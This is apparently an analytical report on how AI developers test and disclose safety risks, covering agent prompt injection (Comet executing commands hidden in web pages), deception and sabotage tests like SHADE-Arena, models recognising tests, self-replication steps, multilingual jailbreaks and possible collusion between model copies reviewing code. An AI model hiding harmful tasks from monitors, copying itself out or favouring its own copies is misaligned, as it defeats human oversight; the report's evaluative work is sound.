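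Staufer and colleagues recorded "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they could confirm that something did not exist. They then gave companies four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter replied, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments. Some companies may therefore have unpublished tests that they did not mention, but because they had a chance to correct the entries, "None found" is somewhat stronger evidence here than it would be from a search alone.

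### Why a test of the model does not cover the agent

A model that reliably refuses when a user asks it to steal data may still steal data when it runs inside a browser agent. In a typical refusal test, the tester types a harmful request and checks the reply. A browser agent also reads web pages written by strangers, and one of those pages may contain hidden instructions to open the user's email and copy out a password. This attack is called prompt injection. Because the user has asked for nothing harmful, the refusal test provides little evidence about whether the attack will work. That depends partly on how the agent separates the user's instructions from the text it reads.

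Security researchers found several weaknesses in Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, in 2025. For example, the agent could carry out commands hidden in a web page, and a crafted web address could extract data from services the user had connected. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet as an agent, no outside testing and no benchmark scores, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection.

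An agent's safety depends as much on its permissions as on the model's judgement. Comet works on its own once a user gives it a task, while ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a purchase. If the same model chose the wrong item to buy in both products, the ChatGPT Agent user might catch the mistake before the purchase, while the Comet user might only discover it afterwards. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference.

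Business agents add another difficulty because the company that sells one may not decide what it does. HubSpot's Breeze lets customers fill in templates to build their own agents on OpenAI's models. By default, these agents ask for approval before they act, but an agent that starts automatically when a record changes can run without it. HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use their agents, and customers have no way to inspect the model. HubSpot reports that a security firm, PacketLabs, tried to break into the system, but it does not give the method or results. Nine agents in the index let customers choose between models from several providers, so even a careful test of an agent with one model would leave other combinations untested.

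Model test results still apply in part to agents built on those models. If a model can answer difficult questions about virology, an agent built on it probably can too, and search tools may help it do better. Since almost all the indexed agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, evaluators can learn a good deal about many products by testing a few models well, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. A worrying capability result for the model is a reason to worry about the agent, but a reassuring result about the model's behaviour in conversation is much weaker evidence of how the agent will behave with a browser and a credit card.

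The index samples prominent products, and reporting may differ for smaller ones. It also counted only information about the agents, so a company got no credit for a thorough card on the underlying model. That rule is right for an index of agents, but it means the 25 blank entries don't belong in a count of untested models.

### Did developers become less open in 2025?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. It covers much more than safety tests, including training data, computing resources and what happens after release. Stanford HAI reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, and concludes that AI companies "grew less transparent".

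The 18-point fall in the average score doesn't necessarily mean that companies disclosed less, because the indicators also changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used indicators that were designed between January and March 2025 and then examined by outside reviewers and an advisory board. If the new indicators require more disclosure, or cover matters that companies have always kept private, the average can fall even when every company discloses exactly what it did before.

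The average could also change if the mix of companies changed or a different share of them cooperated. The team contacted 23 companies, but only seven prepared reports for the index, and the team wrote six more itself. A company that prepares its own report can disclose something for the first time to earn a point, whereas researchers who write one for it are likely to have less information.

A single company can also shift the average score, which was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. If the average covers the 13 companies with reports, the other 12 average about 36. Writer and AI21 Labs also scored far above the rest. None of these three companies makes any of the seven flagship models in Stanford HAI's table, so individual company scores are more useful than the average for readers interested in the most capable models.

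The 2025 average is decent evidence that disclosure was poor in 2025, but it does not show how much disclosure worsened. Measuring that would require scoring the same companies on the same indicators for both years. The average is even less informative about safety results, which are only part of what the index measures.

### Launches since September 2026

These counts are already out of date. Stanford HAI's table stops at models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the agent index stops at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis's count stops at 15 September 2026. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.4, the successor to GLM-5.3, which came closest to a full set of dangerous-capability tests. In late November, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that GLM-5.4 was Z.ai's first model to run some of its layers several times. That design change makes it harder to assume that GLM-5.3's results still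 apply.

None of the counts shows whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek published safety results with their launches of September to December 2026. Finding out requires checking the launches themselves, because a developer's past reporting is an unreliable guide, as the lapses by Google and OpenAI in 2025 showed.

Checking these launches requires both the model's release date and the date of its first safety result, and a model with no result in its first week is worth checking again later. The median delay among the late Chinese results was 42 days, so a model released in late November could easily have no published result until January. A researcher who stopped counting in December would record it as having none.

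## Which severe risks have the fewest published results?

Among the severe risks, harmful manipulation and radiological and nuclear weapons have the fewest published results. Of nine leading developers, only Google describes tests of its flagship model that cover radiological and nuclear weapons, and only Google and Anthropic report dedicated tests of manipulation. Biological weapons and cyberattacks have the most published results. Some gaps affect all these risks, such as how little is published about what happens when several AI agents act together.

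These counts come from the grading sheets in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

### How the index works

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, news reports and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. They sorted the evidence into sheets, which seven outside experts used to give each company letter grades. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each kind of evidence. The Institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

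For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D-, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral an F. These grades also cover things like rewards for outsiders who find faults, so you can't tell from a grade which dangers a company tested for. That information is in the sheets, which list what each developer reported about one flagship model for each risk.

The Institute could not verify the companies' claims and assumed that official reports were true. In the sheets, "Not mentioned" means only that its staff found no public report. The models covered also become outdated quickly. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol about three weeks after the cutoff for evidence.

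The table below counts the developers whose sheets list at least one relevant test. The last two columns compare the counts for the same seven companies with those from an earlier sheet that the Future of Life Institute compiled in 2025.

| Risk | Developers with listed tests, June 2026 | Of seven companies, 2025 | Same seven, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | 4 | 5 |
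| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Google | 1 | 1 |
| Cyberattack | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | 4 | 5 |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | 3 | 4 |
| Deception and sabotage | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | 3 | 5 |
| Harmful manipulation | Anthropic, Google | no row | 2 |

Neither edition has a separate row for radiological and nuclear weapons, so the counts for them come from the descriptions of the tests. The 2026 sheets have 45 cells, of which 24 are blank. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral reported no risk tests in any row, which accounts for 20 of the blanks. Three of the other four are for manipulation.

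All of the growth since 2025 came from Meta and xAI. The Future of Life Institute found no model card for xAI's Grok 3, and Meta said in its entries for Llama 4 that it had tested for weapons and cyberattacks but gave no numbers. A year later, Meta published a report on its Muse Spark model with more than 50 pages on these risks.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Biology tests range from multiple-choice questions to long sessions with experts. One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.5 takes 52 laboratory protocols and asks three questions about what went wrong in each. Twelve scientists with PhDs answered the same questions, and OpenAI compares the model's score with their 80th percentile, 36.4%. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test how far Claude Opus 4.7 could help with a catastrophic weapon. They found the model good at pulling together published research but weak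 when a plan needed a new approach.

According to the Future of Life Institute, four of the five developers stated what their results meant for safety. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" but below "Critical", the top level in its safety framework. Meta concluded that Muse Spark would be high-risk without safeguards, and Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Opus 4.7. Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below its alert threshold, the score at which Google examines a model more closely. xAI compared Grok 4.1 with other models but assigned no risk level.

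Chemical weapons get much less attention than biological ones, although the sheet puts both in one row. It lists no dedicated chemical weapons test for OpenAI, which says it prioritizes biology because a biological attack could do more harm.

The larger omission is uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people. None of the nine developers reported one for its current flagship. Anthropic had run two for its previous model, Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts worked out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of a randomised uplift trial by OpenAI since GPT-5. Google's report includes early results from an outside laboratory's trial, in which novices did physical lab work with or without AI help. However, the Google model tested was the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

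Developers may have judged that a new trial for every release would take too long. Skipping a trial is reasonable when a new model is only slightly better than the previous one. It becomes a problem after several small improvements, because the most recent trial was then run on a much weaker model, and question sets alone can't show whether a novice could now finish the work.

### Radiological and nuclear weapons

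Developers often use the label "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) for tests that are nearly all about biology. In 2025, Anthropic used it for Claude Opus 4, but the Future of Life Institute listed only biology tests and expert sessions under that label. Google was the exception, with open-ended questions that specialists assessed in the biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Google's 2026 questions also cover all four kinds of weapon and vary the imagined attacker's skills and resources. However, Google's sheets give no separate nuclear score, so readers can't tell how the model did on the nuclear questions.

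Secrecy explains part of this. A convincing nuclear test needs questions whose answers governments classify, and a company can't simply hire someone to write them. The EU's Code of Practice suggests "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which use unclassified problems that require similar skills. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) also cites the sensitivity of nuclear information and says it is uncertain which safeguards developers should build.

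The same update gives a reason for putting these tests lower on the list than biology: physical barriers and mature security systems protect nuclear materials and facilities. xAI gave a similar reason for not testing Grok 4. The Frontier Model Forum nevertheless considers assessment essential, because AI could help attackers overcome those barriers or sabotage a civilian nuclear plant.

Sabotage of a nuclear plant overlaps with cyberattack and needs a different test from questions about weapon design. The industry hasn't yet agreed on either test. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* still lists a shared understanding of threats and evaluations among its aims. The lack of published results on nuclear sabotage therefore seems to reflect the lack of an agreed method more than a refusal to run a known test. For basic nuclear knowledge, Google has shown that a developer can at least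 ask specialists to probe the model, so where results are missing, developers either haven't tested for it or haven't disclosed what they found.

### Cyberattack

Many cyber tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These tests are now too easy to show which of the best models is more dangerous. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a set of 35 challenges on its first attempt, and OpenAI's professional-level exercises are also too easy for GPT-5.5.

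Developers have responded with harder tasks. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.7 could turn a set of known crashes in a simplified copy of part of the Firefox browser into working attacks. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search for unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software. The model did better than earlier ones but could not build a complete attack on its own, so OpenAI rated it below "Critical". Meta also tested social engineering, or tricking people into giving access. xAI reported two standard tests for Grok 4.1.

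The Future of Life Institute's sheets show why scores from different developers are hard to compare. A tester can count a challenge as solved only if the model succeeds on one attempt, or if it succeeds on any of several attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves each challenge in 10% of attempts would score about 10% if allowed one attempt, 72% if allowed 12 and 96% if allowed 30. Anthropic allowed one attempt for its 96% result, OpenAI allowed 12 in its exercises, and Meta reported results for up to 30. Allowing more attempts makes sense when a real attacker could keep trying unnoticed, but less so when the first failure would set off an alarm.

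Results also depend on the settings tested. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking ability with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation on each answer, and the model did significantly worse with the mode on. Cyberattack was also the only risk on which the model reached Google's alert threshold. For most of the other risks, the sheet lists Deep Think as the version Google tested. If the model is stronger without Deep Think there too, those reassuring results understate its abilities.

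This is a problem of elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability, for example by giving it tools or removing its refusal training. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta describe several such methods. xAI says only that it removed safeguards, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral describe none. A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

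Z.ai reported that GLM-5 solved 43.2% of the tasks in CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce flaws in real software. Z.ai presented this as an achievement and drew no conclusion about risk, so the Future of Life Institute did not count it as risk assessment. The score is still useful as a measure of what the model can do. Anthropic reported far more, but its safety framework sets no threshold for cyber ability, so readers don't know what score would have delayed the release.

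### Automated AI research

If AI systems could do most of the work of building better AI systems, progress might become too fast for anyone to test each new model properly. Developers look for signs of this ability by giving models research and engineering tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments and on 20 problems that had each held up its staff for at least a day. Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, which take human engineers several hours each, and left out the two that need internet access.

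All four developers that reported results concluded that their models were below the level of concern. Anthropic's conclusion for Opus 4.7 depends least on such tests. The company runs research tasks but, according to the Future of Life Institute, doesn't use them for the decision. It looks instead at whether AI's own contribution is making the capabilities of its successive models improve at least twice as fast as before. It also considers whether Claude could fully replace its research staff, especially the senior ones. The executive in charge of its safety framework judges this from daily work with the model and conversations with employees.

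This approach makes sense because a model can be excellent at short, well-defined tasks and still be poor at deciding which experiment to run next, and people who work with it every day will notice. But outsiders can't repeat their judgement, and a change in the rate of progress shows up only after several models, when the acceleration has already begun. Anyone can compare task scores, but nobody knows what score would mean that a model can replace a researcher.

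xAI reported nothing on this risk for Grok 4.1. One panellist listed the omission among the "gaping holes" in its assessment.

### Deception, sabotage and self-replication

Tests for loss of control assess whether a model would work against the people in charge of it, and whether it could do so unnoticed. In SHADE-Arena, one of the tests Anthropic used, a model has to complete a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one while a monitor watches for suspicious behaviour. Google gave Gemini 3.1 Pro four challenges on stealth and 11 on whether it understands its own situation, such as being a model under supervision. These tests measure ability. OpenAI tested propensity by taking records of coding agents at work inside the company, having GPT-5.5 continue from the same starting points with simulated tools, and grading any misbehaviour by severity.

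OpenAI described GPT-5.5 as "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models but found no severe cases. Anthropic called the risk from Opus 4.7 "very low", but higher than for its models before Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable system released only under restrictions. Meta rated the risk from Muse Spark "moderate or lower". xAI reported two tests, on lying and on flattering users, and Grok 4.1 did worse than its predecessor on both.

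A good result on such a test is hard to interpret because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Google's staff read transcripts to look for this, and Meta had Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, test for it. Google also treats misalignment as an exploratory area, with no fixed rule for how much risk is acceptable, so even a bad score would not automatically lead to a particular decision.

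Self-replication gets the least attention of the three. To replicate, a model would have to copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), obtain computers to run on, install itself and avoid being shut down. The Future of Life Institute wants developers to test for autonomous replication, but its sheets have no row for replication. The closest test listed is Meta's, which checks whether Muse Spark tries to copy itself out of its environment as a step towards some other goal. OpenAI says it has no evidence that GPT-5.5 could copy itself out or would try. The sheets list no test of the later steps, so they don't show whether an escaped model could keep itself running.

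### Harmful manipulation

Google and Anthropic both test for manipulation, but they measure different things. Google had people talk with Gemini 3.1 Pro and compared how often their beliefs changed with how often this happened without AI. The odds of a change were at most 3.6 times as high with the model. If 20% of people changed their minds without AI, for example, that ratio would mean about 47% did with it. Google also used simulated conversations to measure how often the model used manipulative techniques. Google judged the results to be below its alert threshold, partly because the earlier Gemini 3 Pro had done just as well.

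Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.7 could run influence campaigns to discourage people from voting and to stir up political division, varying how much a simulated social media platform resisted. Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 in both scenarios, but Anthropic concluded that the model would still need a person to direct most of the work. The test didn't measure whether anyone would have believed the campaigns. Google's test doesn't measure whether a model could organise one, so a developer would need both tests to assess the risk properly.

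The Future of Life Institute found no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5, although OpenAI already has such a test, MakeMePay. Meta's social engineering results cover one form of manipulation, tricking employees, but not political persuasion.

Google also added manipulation to its safety framework, which gives it a reason to report a result each time. A developer whose framework doesn't mention a risk loses nothing by not reporting results for it.

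### Why one study found no tests for loss of control

A widely repeated finding from 2025 makes the gaps look larger than they are. Prandi and colleagues had an AI model sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice names. On average, 61.6% of each benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination, or making things up, and 31.2% for unreliable performance. These figures overlap because one question can count under both. None of the questions tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate itself or automate AI development.

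The sorting was reasonably accurate. On a sample of 597 questions, the AI model agreed substantially with human experts about abilities, and more closely about tendencies. Even if it made a fair number of errors, the risks it found to have no coverage would still not be well covered.

But the zero applies only to the six benchmarks. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplied 89% of the questions. The others were also mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning, which nobody would expect to reveal whether a model can hide from its supervisors. Prandi and colleagues chose from benchmarks that developers often report, but they left out tests of coding and several others in their own list, such as SecureBio and SWE-bench. Anthropic and OpenAI were using SWE-bench to assess automated AI research that year.

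Developers' own tests of dangerous capabilities were not in the sample either. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 sheet lists five Google tests on evading oversight that Google had made public. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies use more specialised, often confidential tests, but argue that these aren't part of a standard system for holding companies publicly accountable. That is a fair complaint about standardisation, but it doesn't support the claim that nobody was testing for loss of control.

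The study's figure for manipulation, by contrast, overstates coverage. It is 88.2%, the highest of the four EU risks, because the researchers counted questions about hallucination and bias as relevant to manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, concerned manipulation itself. The smaller figure is the better guide, because getting a fact wrong doesn't show that a model can deceive a voter. It also fits the shortage of manipulation results in developers' own reports.

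### Languages other than English

Most published weapons and cyber tests are in English, though attackers can write in any language a model understands. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. These benchmarks mainly test for harms such as hate speech, and few cover weapons or hacking.

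The best evidence on what English tests miss comes from a joint exercise that Singapore led with government bodies from Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere. The exercise tested safeguards with more than 6,000 translated prompts, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the ten languages included Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and that the harms included crime and breaches of privacy. Protection against jailbreaks was consistently weakest, especially outside English. AI graders also disagreed noticeably with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu, so a developer that relies on automatic grading could miss these weaknesses.

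An average across languages can hide such a weakness. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests in nine languages and 60% in a tenth would average 95%, but an attacker using the tenth language would get an answer 40% of the time. Attackers can also get past filters by mixing languages in one message or writing a language in a different alphabet. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results for each language separately. It also advises testing the model and the finished product separately, because nobody yet knows whether the failures come from the model's training, the filters around it or both.

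Tests in English may also underestimate what a model can do. Some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages, and a model may draw on it more readily when asked in those languages. The same answer could be more useful to an attacker in some countries, such as those with few controls on biological materials.

Translating existing tests would be the cheapest remedy, but translation can distort questions, and each new translator might leak dangerous details. Export controls can also prevent foreign experts from seeing the questions. A good test needs people who know both the language and a subject such as virology, and few people do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests full testing in a small group of priority languages, basic testing in more, and a minimum standard for the rest. It recommends wider coverage for jailbreaks, since an attacker can use a language that hardly any ordinary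 customers speak.

### Models used inside the company

Developers often use a new model themselves before they release it. Employees may let it write code or run experiments with access that no customer would get, so this period would give a model its best opportunity to sabotage AI research. Outsiders can learn little about this period from published tests. The Future of Life Institute limited its sheet on dangerous capabilities to released models because companies disclose so little about internal use.

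OpenAI told the Institute that outside testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after the company had begun using it widely. Any danger they found would already have been present inside OpenAI. Meta said that outside tests of Muse Spark came before broad internal use. The sheets give no timing for Anthropic or Google. (The panel's written findings say that OpenAI alone disclosed this, but the Institute's own sheet also has Meta's answer.)

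Some tests do bear on internal use. OpenAI replayed its coding agents' work, and Anthropic reviewed a trial period of internal use and monitors how its staff use Claude. Google's outside testers acted out situations in which a model does AI research within a company and might sabotage it. But developers publish these results at release, after the first weeks or months of internal use. State laws in California, New York and Illinois likewise require developers to publish risk assessments before or when they deploy a new model. A model that a company uses only internally may never get a system card.

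### Several agents acting together

None of the tests in the 2026 sheets is described as measuring how several AI agents behave as a group. Prandi and colleagues searched six benchmarks for questions about AI systems colluding against people's interests, and about conflict or poor coordination between AI systems, and found none. Like their other zeros, this is better evidence about those six benchmarks than about the whole field, but here developers' own reports don't fill the gap.

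Tests of a single agent can miss these problems. For example, a company might use one copy of a model to write code and another to check it. If the checker misses 10% of harmful changes, adding a second checker with the same miss rate would reduce this to 1%, provided the two fail independently. But two copies of the same model probably miss many of the same changes, so the combined rate could be close to 10%. It could be even higher if the checkers recognise the author as a copy of themselves and judge its code more leniently.

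A first test would not be hard to design. The tester could plant a harmful change in code attributed to one agent, ask a copy of that agent to review it, and then repeat the test with the code attributed to a human or another company's model. If the reviewer misses more when the supposed author is a copy of itself, the developer has found a problem that testing a single agent would not reveal. Larger groups, such as those that customers can run with Grok 4.20, are harder to test because their behaviour may depend on the number of agents, what they can say to each other and how long they run.

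## Why are bias, privacy, environmental and labour effects reported so little?

Developers probably report little about these effects because doing so rarely helps to sell a model and the law seldom requires it. The lack of agreed tests explains some of the gap in reporting on bias and privacy, but not the gap on energy use, since some developers used to report it.

Most of the evidence comes from Reuel and colleagues, who examined how 186 reports published with a model and 248 later sources cover social effects. They also interviewed ten people about why these effects so often go unreported.

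### What developers report at release

The table below shows how many of the 186 releases came with any information on each effect, even a vague remark. The average scores for detail (0–3) combine the study's quarterly figures, weighted by the number of releases. The last column counts results from outsiders.

| Effect | Releases with anything reported | Average detail at release | Results from outsiders |
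|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 0.91 | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 86 (46%) | 0.54 | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 77 (41%) | 0.66 | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65 (35%) | 0.72 | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 (33%) | 0.70 | 465 |
| Privacy | 32 (17%) | 0.28 | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 15 (8%) | 0.12 | 0 |

The 41% for environmental costs looks better than it is, because naming the chips and the training time is enough to score 1. The averages imply that at least 32 of the 77 releases scored no higher than that. Only 8.06% of releases came with any information about the people who label training data and screen harmful material, and the study found no outside results on this topic.

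### How much more do outsiders report?

In the study's best-known comparison, developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average and outsiders' reports scored 2.64. Much of this difference comes from how the reports enter the data. Every release gets seven scores, so a model card that omits privacy adds a zero. A research paper enters the data only if it tested something, and it gets no zeros for the subjects it didn't cover.

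It helps to separate how often developers report something from how much detail they give when they do. They reported something in 429 of the 1,302 cells for new releases, or 33%, and those cells scored 1.70 on average. Multiplying the two gives the average for all release reports:

$$0.33 \times 1.70 \approx 0.56.$$

The 0.77 seems to include reports that developers published later, which scored about 2 on average by the same arithmetic. The fairer comparison is therefore 1.70 against 2.64, which halves the gap. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the type of document. The outside papers were all peer-reviewed, and reviewers expect a full description of the methods, while a model card has to cover many subjects briefly.

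Reuel and colleagues also used a statistical model to adjust for differences between providers, countries and years. In six categories, the odds of a higher score were roughly 9 to 100 times lower for developers than for outsiders. But the model uses the same zeros, so it doesn't solve the problem. They say the gap holds in all seven categories, but for labour there are no outside results to compare, and the model's estimate is consistent with developers scoring either higher or lower than outsiders.

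The finding that developers left two-thirds of the cells empty at release is more useful, and it doesn't depend on such a comparison. The 2.64 score indicates that outsiders describe their tests well, but it doesn't measure the quality of the tests.

### Which developers report more

| Developer | Releases | Bias | Privacy | Environment | Labour | All seven effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
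| Google | 15 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

Meta's high environmental score shows that a large company can report its models' environmental effects. Its model card for Llama 3.3 70B, for example, lists training emissions of 11,390 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a paper on how companies can account for emissions from the AI they use.

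Small differences in the last column mean little. For example, DeepSeek scores slightly higher than OpenAI only because it reported more about financial costs. Without that category, OpenAI scores 0.82 and DeepSeek 0.67.

Counting only what developers publish at launch misses later reports. Mistral scored zero for the environment, but in July 2025 it published a detailed environmental report on Mistral Large 2, a model it had released the year before. Fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after its release. These reports are useful, but they came too late for anyone choosing a model at launch.

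### When environmental reporting fell

The average environmental score was 1.71 for releases in 2022, 0.58 in 2023, 0.65 in 2024 and 0.23 in the first three quarters of 2025. Reuel and colleagues date the decline to after the third quarter of 2023, but the yearly averages suggest that the largest fall came earlier, between 2022 and 2023, and that a second followed in 2025.

A change in who was releasing models could explain part of the first fall. Universities and non-profits report more about the environment than companies do, and the 2022 average covers only 17 releases. But the study also found that reporting became rarer and less detailed across successive releases from the same developer. Meta, for instance, described bias tests in detail for its early models, OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

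Other counts also point to a decline. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) examined the research organisation Epoch AI's list of notable models. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models on the list came with no environmental figures and no data from which outsiders could estimate them. Models that disclosed neither accounted for 84% of language-model use, measured in tokens, the pieces of text that models process. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the example of AI21 Labs, which disclosed in 2024 that it had used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy but gave no figure in 2025.

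Reporting on some effects increased in the third quarter of 2025. The average across all seven rose from 0.28 to 0.66, with bias rising from 0.32 to 1.09 and privacy from 0 to 0.64. Environmental reporting fell further, from 0.27 to 0.18, and labour stayed at zero. The increase may not be the start of a trend, because the quarter had only 11 releases and replacing one blank with a detailed bias report would raise the bias average by 0.27.

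### What the interviews can show

The interviews took place in September and October 2025 and lasted 45 to 90 minutes each. Only five of the ten interviewees worked for companies, while two worked for non-profits, two for universities and one for a civil society organisation. The researchers found them through their own contacts and further introductions. They kept the employers anonymous, so readers can't tell whether anyone from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic took part.

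Under the interview guide, interviewers were to show people the charts of reporting trends before asking for explanations. The guide also listed legal risk and harm to reputation as examples of possible barriers. This is a reasonable way to collect possible explanations, but it can't show how common each one is, and some people may have agreed with a reason they wouldn't have come up with on their own.

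### Testing the reasons against the record

The lack of an agreed method makes bias hard to evaluate. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested a small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on descriptions of Christian and Muslim men and women in several jobs. They set 5% as the rate of stereotyped words at which an auditor would typically object. The model exceeded that rate for all four groups when it continued a story, but for none when it wrote a human-resources memo. An auditor who used only one of these tasks could therefore honestly report either result, depending on the task.

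Even without a settled method for measuring bias, developers could publish results for several tasks. Outsiders have the same problem and have produced 465 bias results, so it can't be the whole reason developers report so few.

Reuel and colleagues also blame a lack of reliable methods for the gaps in reporting on privacy and labour. This is plausible for privacy, because a tester can check whether a model repeats personal details from its training data, but an eleventh prompt might extract someone's address after ten have failed. The explanation is less convincing for labour, because a developer could publish how many people labelled its data, where they live and what they earn without inventing a test, and the study lists existing standards for fair online work.

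Fear for their reputation could lead companies to report either more or less. One company employee said that "the environment has become a touchy subject", so companies report nothing. A university researcher said that companies pay close attention to toxic output because it could embarrass them, and sensitive content is the most widely reported effect. Perhaps companies are more willing to report problems they can fix cheaply. Training a model to refuse slurs costs much less than cutting a data centre's electricity use. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

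The political explanation rests mainly on one employee of an American company, who said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current climate. A simple version of this explanation doesn't fit the dates, because bias scores fell from 0.87 to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, before the change of government in the United States. A year later, they were higher than in any quarter of 2024. This is a rough test because different companies release models in each quarter, and politics may still have affected individual companies.

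The same employee said that evaluations often run only if they help a product succeed or "if regulation forces us". This explanation has better support. A lack of methods can't explain why some developers stopped publishing energy figures, since they clearly knew how to produce them. At least some other information was missing because nobody had pressed companies for it. When the Transparency Index asked companies for standardised reports in 2024, they made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators. Some of this information was about labour, and several companies said that they used no human labour to create training data.

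This evidence shows that pressure affects what companies report. We can't tell from it how much of the underreporting is due to customers' lack of interest and how much to the lack of legal duties, because the study didn't compare companies with different customers or models under different laws.

One non-profit interviewee mentioned a shortage of research staff. That may limit what small developers report, but Google and OpenAI can afford the work, and non-profits report more on environmental effects than companies do.

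### What only the developer knows

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by testing a model's answers, but for others they need facts about how the developer built and runs the model.

| Effect | What outsiders can find out | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and sensitive content | Stereotypes, insults and refusals in the model's answers | How it selected and filtered the training data |
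| Privacy | Whether the model repeats personal details | Which users' data it used for training, and how it told them |
| Environment | The energy an open model uses on the tester's own computer | Energy use in its data centres, including for failed training runs |
| Labour | What workers say about their jobs | Who worked on a particular model, where, and for what pay |

Labour effects are the hardest for outsiders to link to a model. Journalists and researchers can interview workers, but a worker may not know which model the work is for. The study's search rules excluded newspaper investigations, so outsiders may still be investigating these jobs even though the study found no outside results.

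Outsiders can often make a fair estimate of the energy used to train a model if they know the hardware. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) tested such a method on 292 models whose developers had published their total training emissions, and about 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published figure. These models came from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site where fewer than 0.2% of models disclose any environmental footprint. The method may work less well for models that don't disclose one, and the largest closed models are even harder to estimate because outsiders don't know how much computation went into them.

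Estimates of the energy used to answer a question can be much further off. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, outside benchmarks overstate this energy use by a factor of 4 to 20, largely because they assume a computer handles one request at a time, while commercial services handle many together. If a machine uses 1 watt-hour to answer one request but 2 watt-hours to answer eight at once, each request in the group needs 0.25 watt-hours. One outside estimate for a medium-length Gemini prompt was 1.6 to 2.2 watt-hours, but Google reported a median of 0.24.

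The figure also depends on what the developer counts. The Decoder reproduced Google's breakdown, in which AI chips use 58% of the energy and other computer parts, idle machines and overheads such as cooling use the rest. A narrower method would lower Google's figure from 0.24 watt-hours to 0.10.

Companies have a reason to correct these overestimates by publishing their own figures for energy use per prompt. But total use also depends on the number of prompts, which few developers publish. Even at 0.24 watt-hours each, a billion prompts use 240 megawatt-hours.

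Some facts are hard even for developers to get. One company interviewee said that some firms that rent out computing power won't reveal the zip code of their data centres. Developers need the location to estimate emissions accurately, because emissions per unit of electricity vary more than fivefold between regions of the United States.

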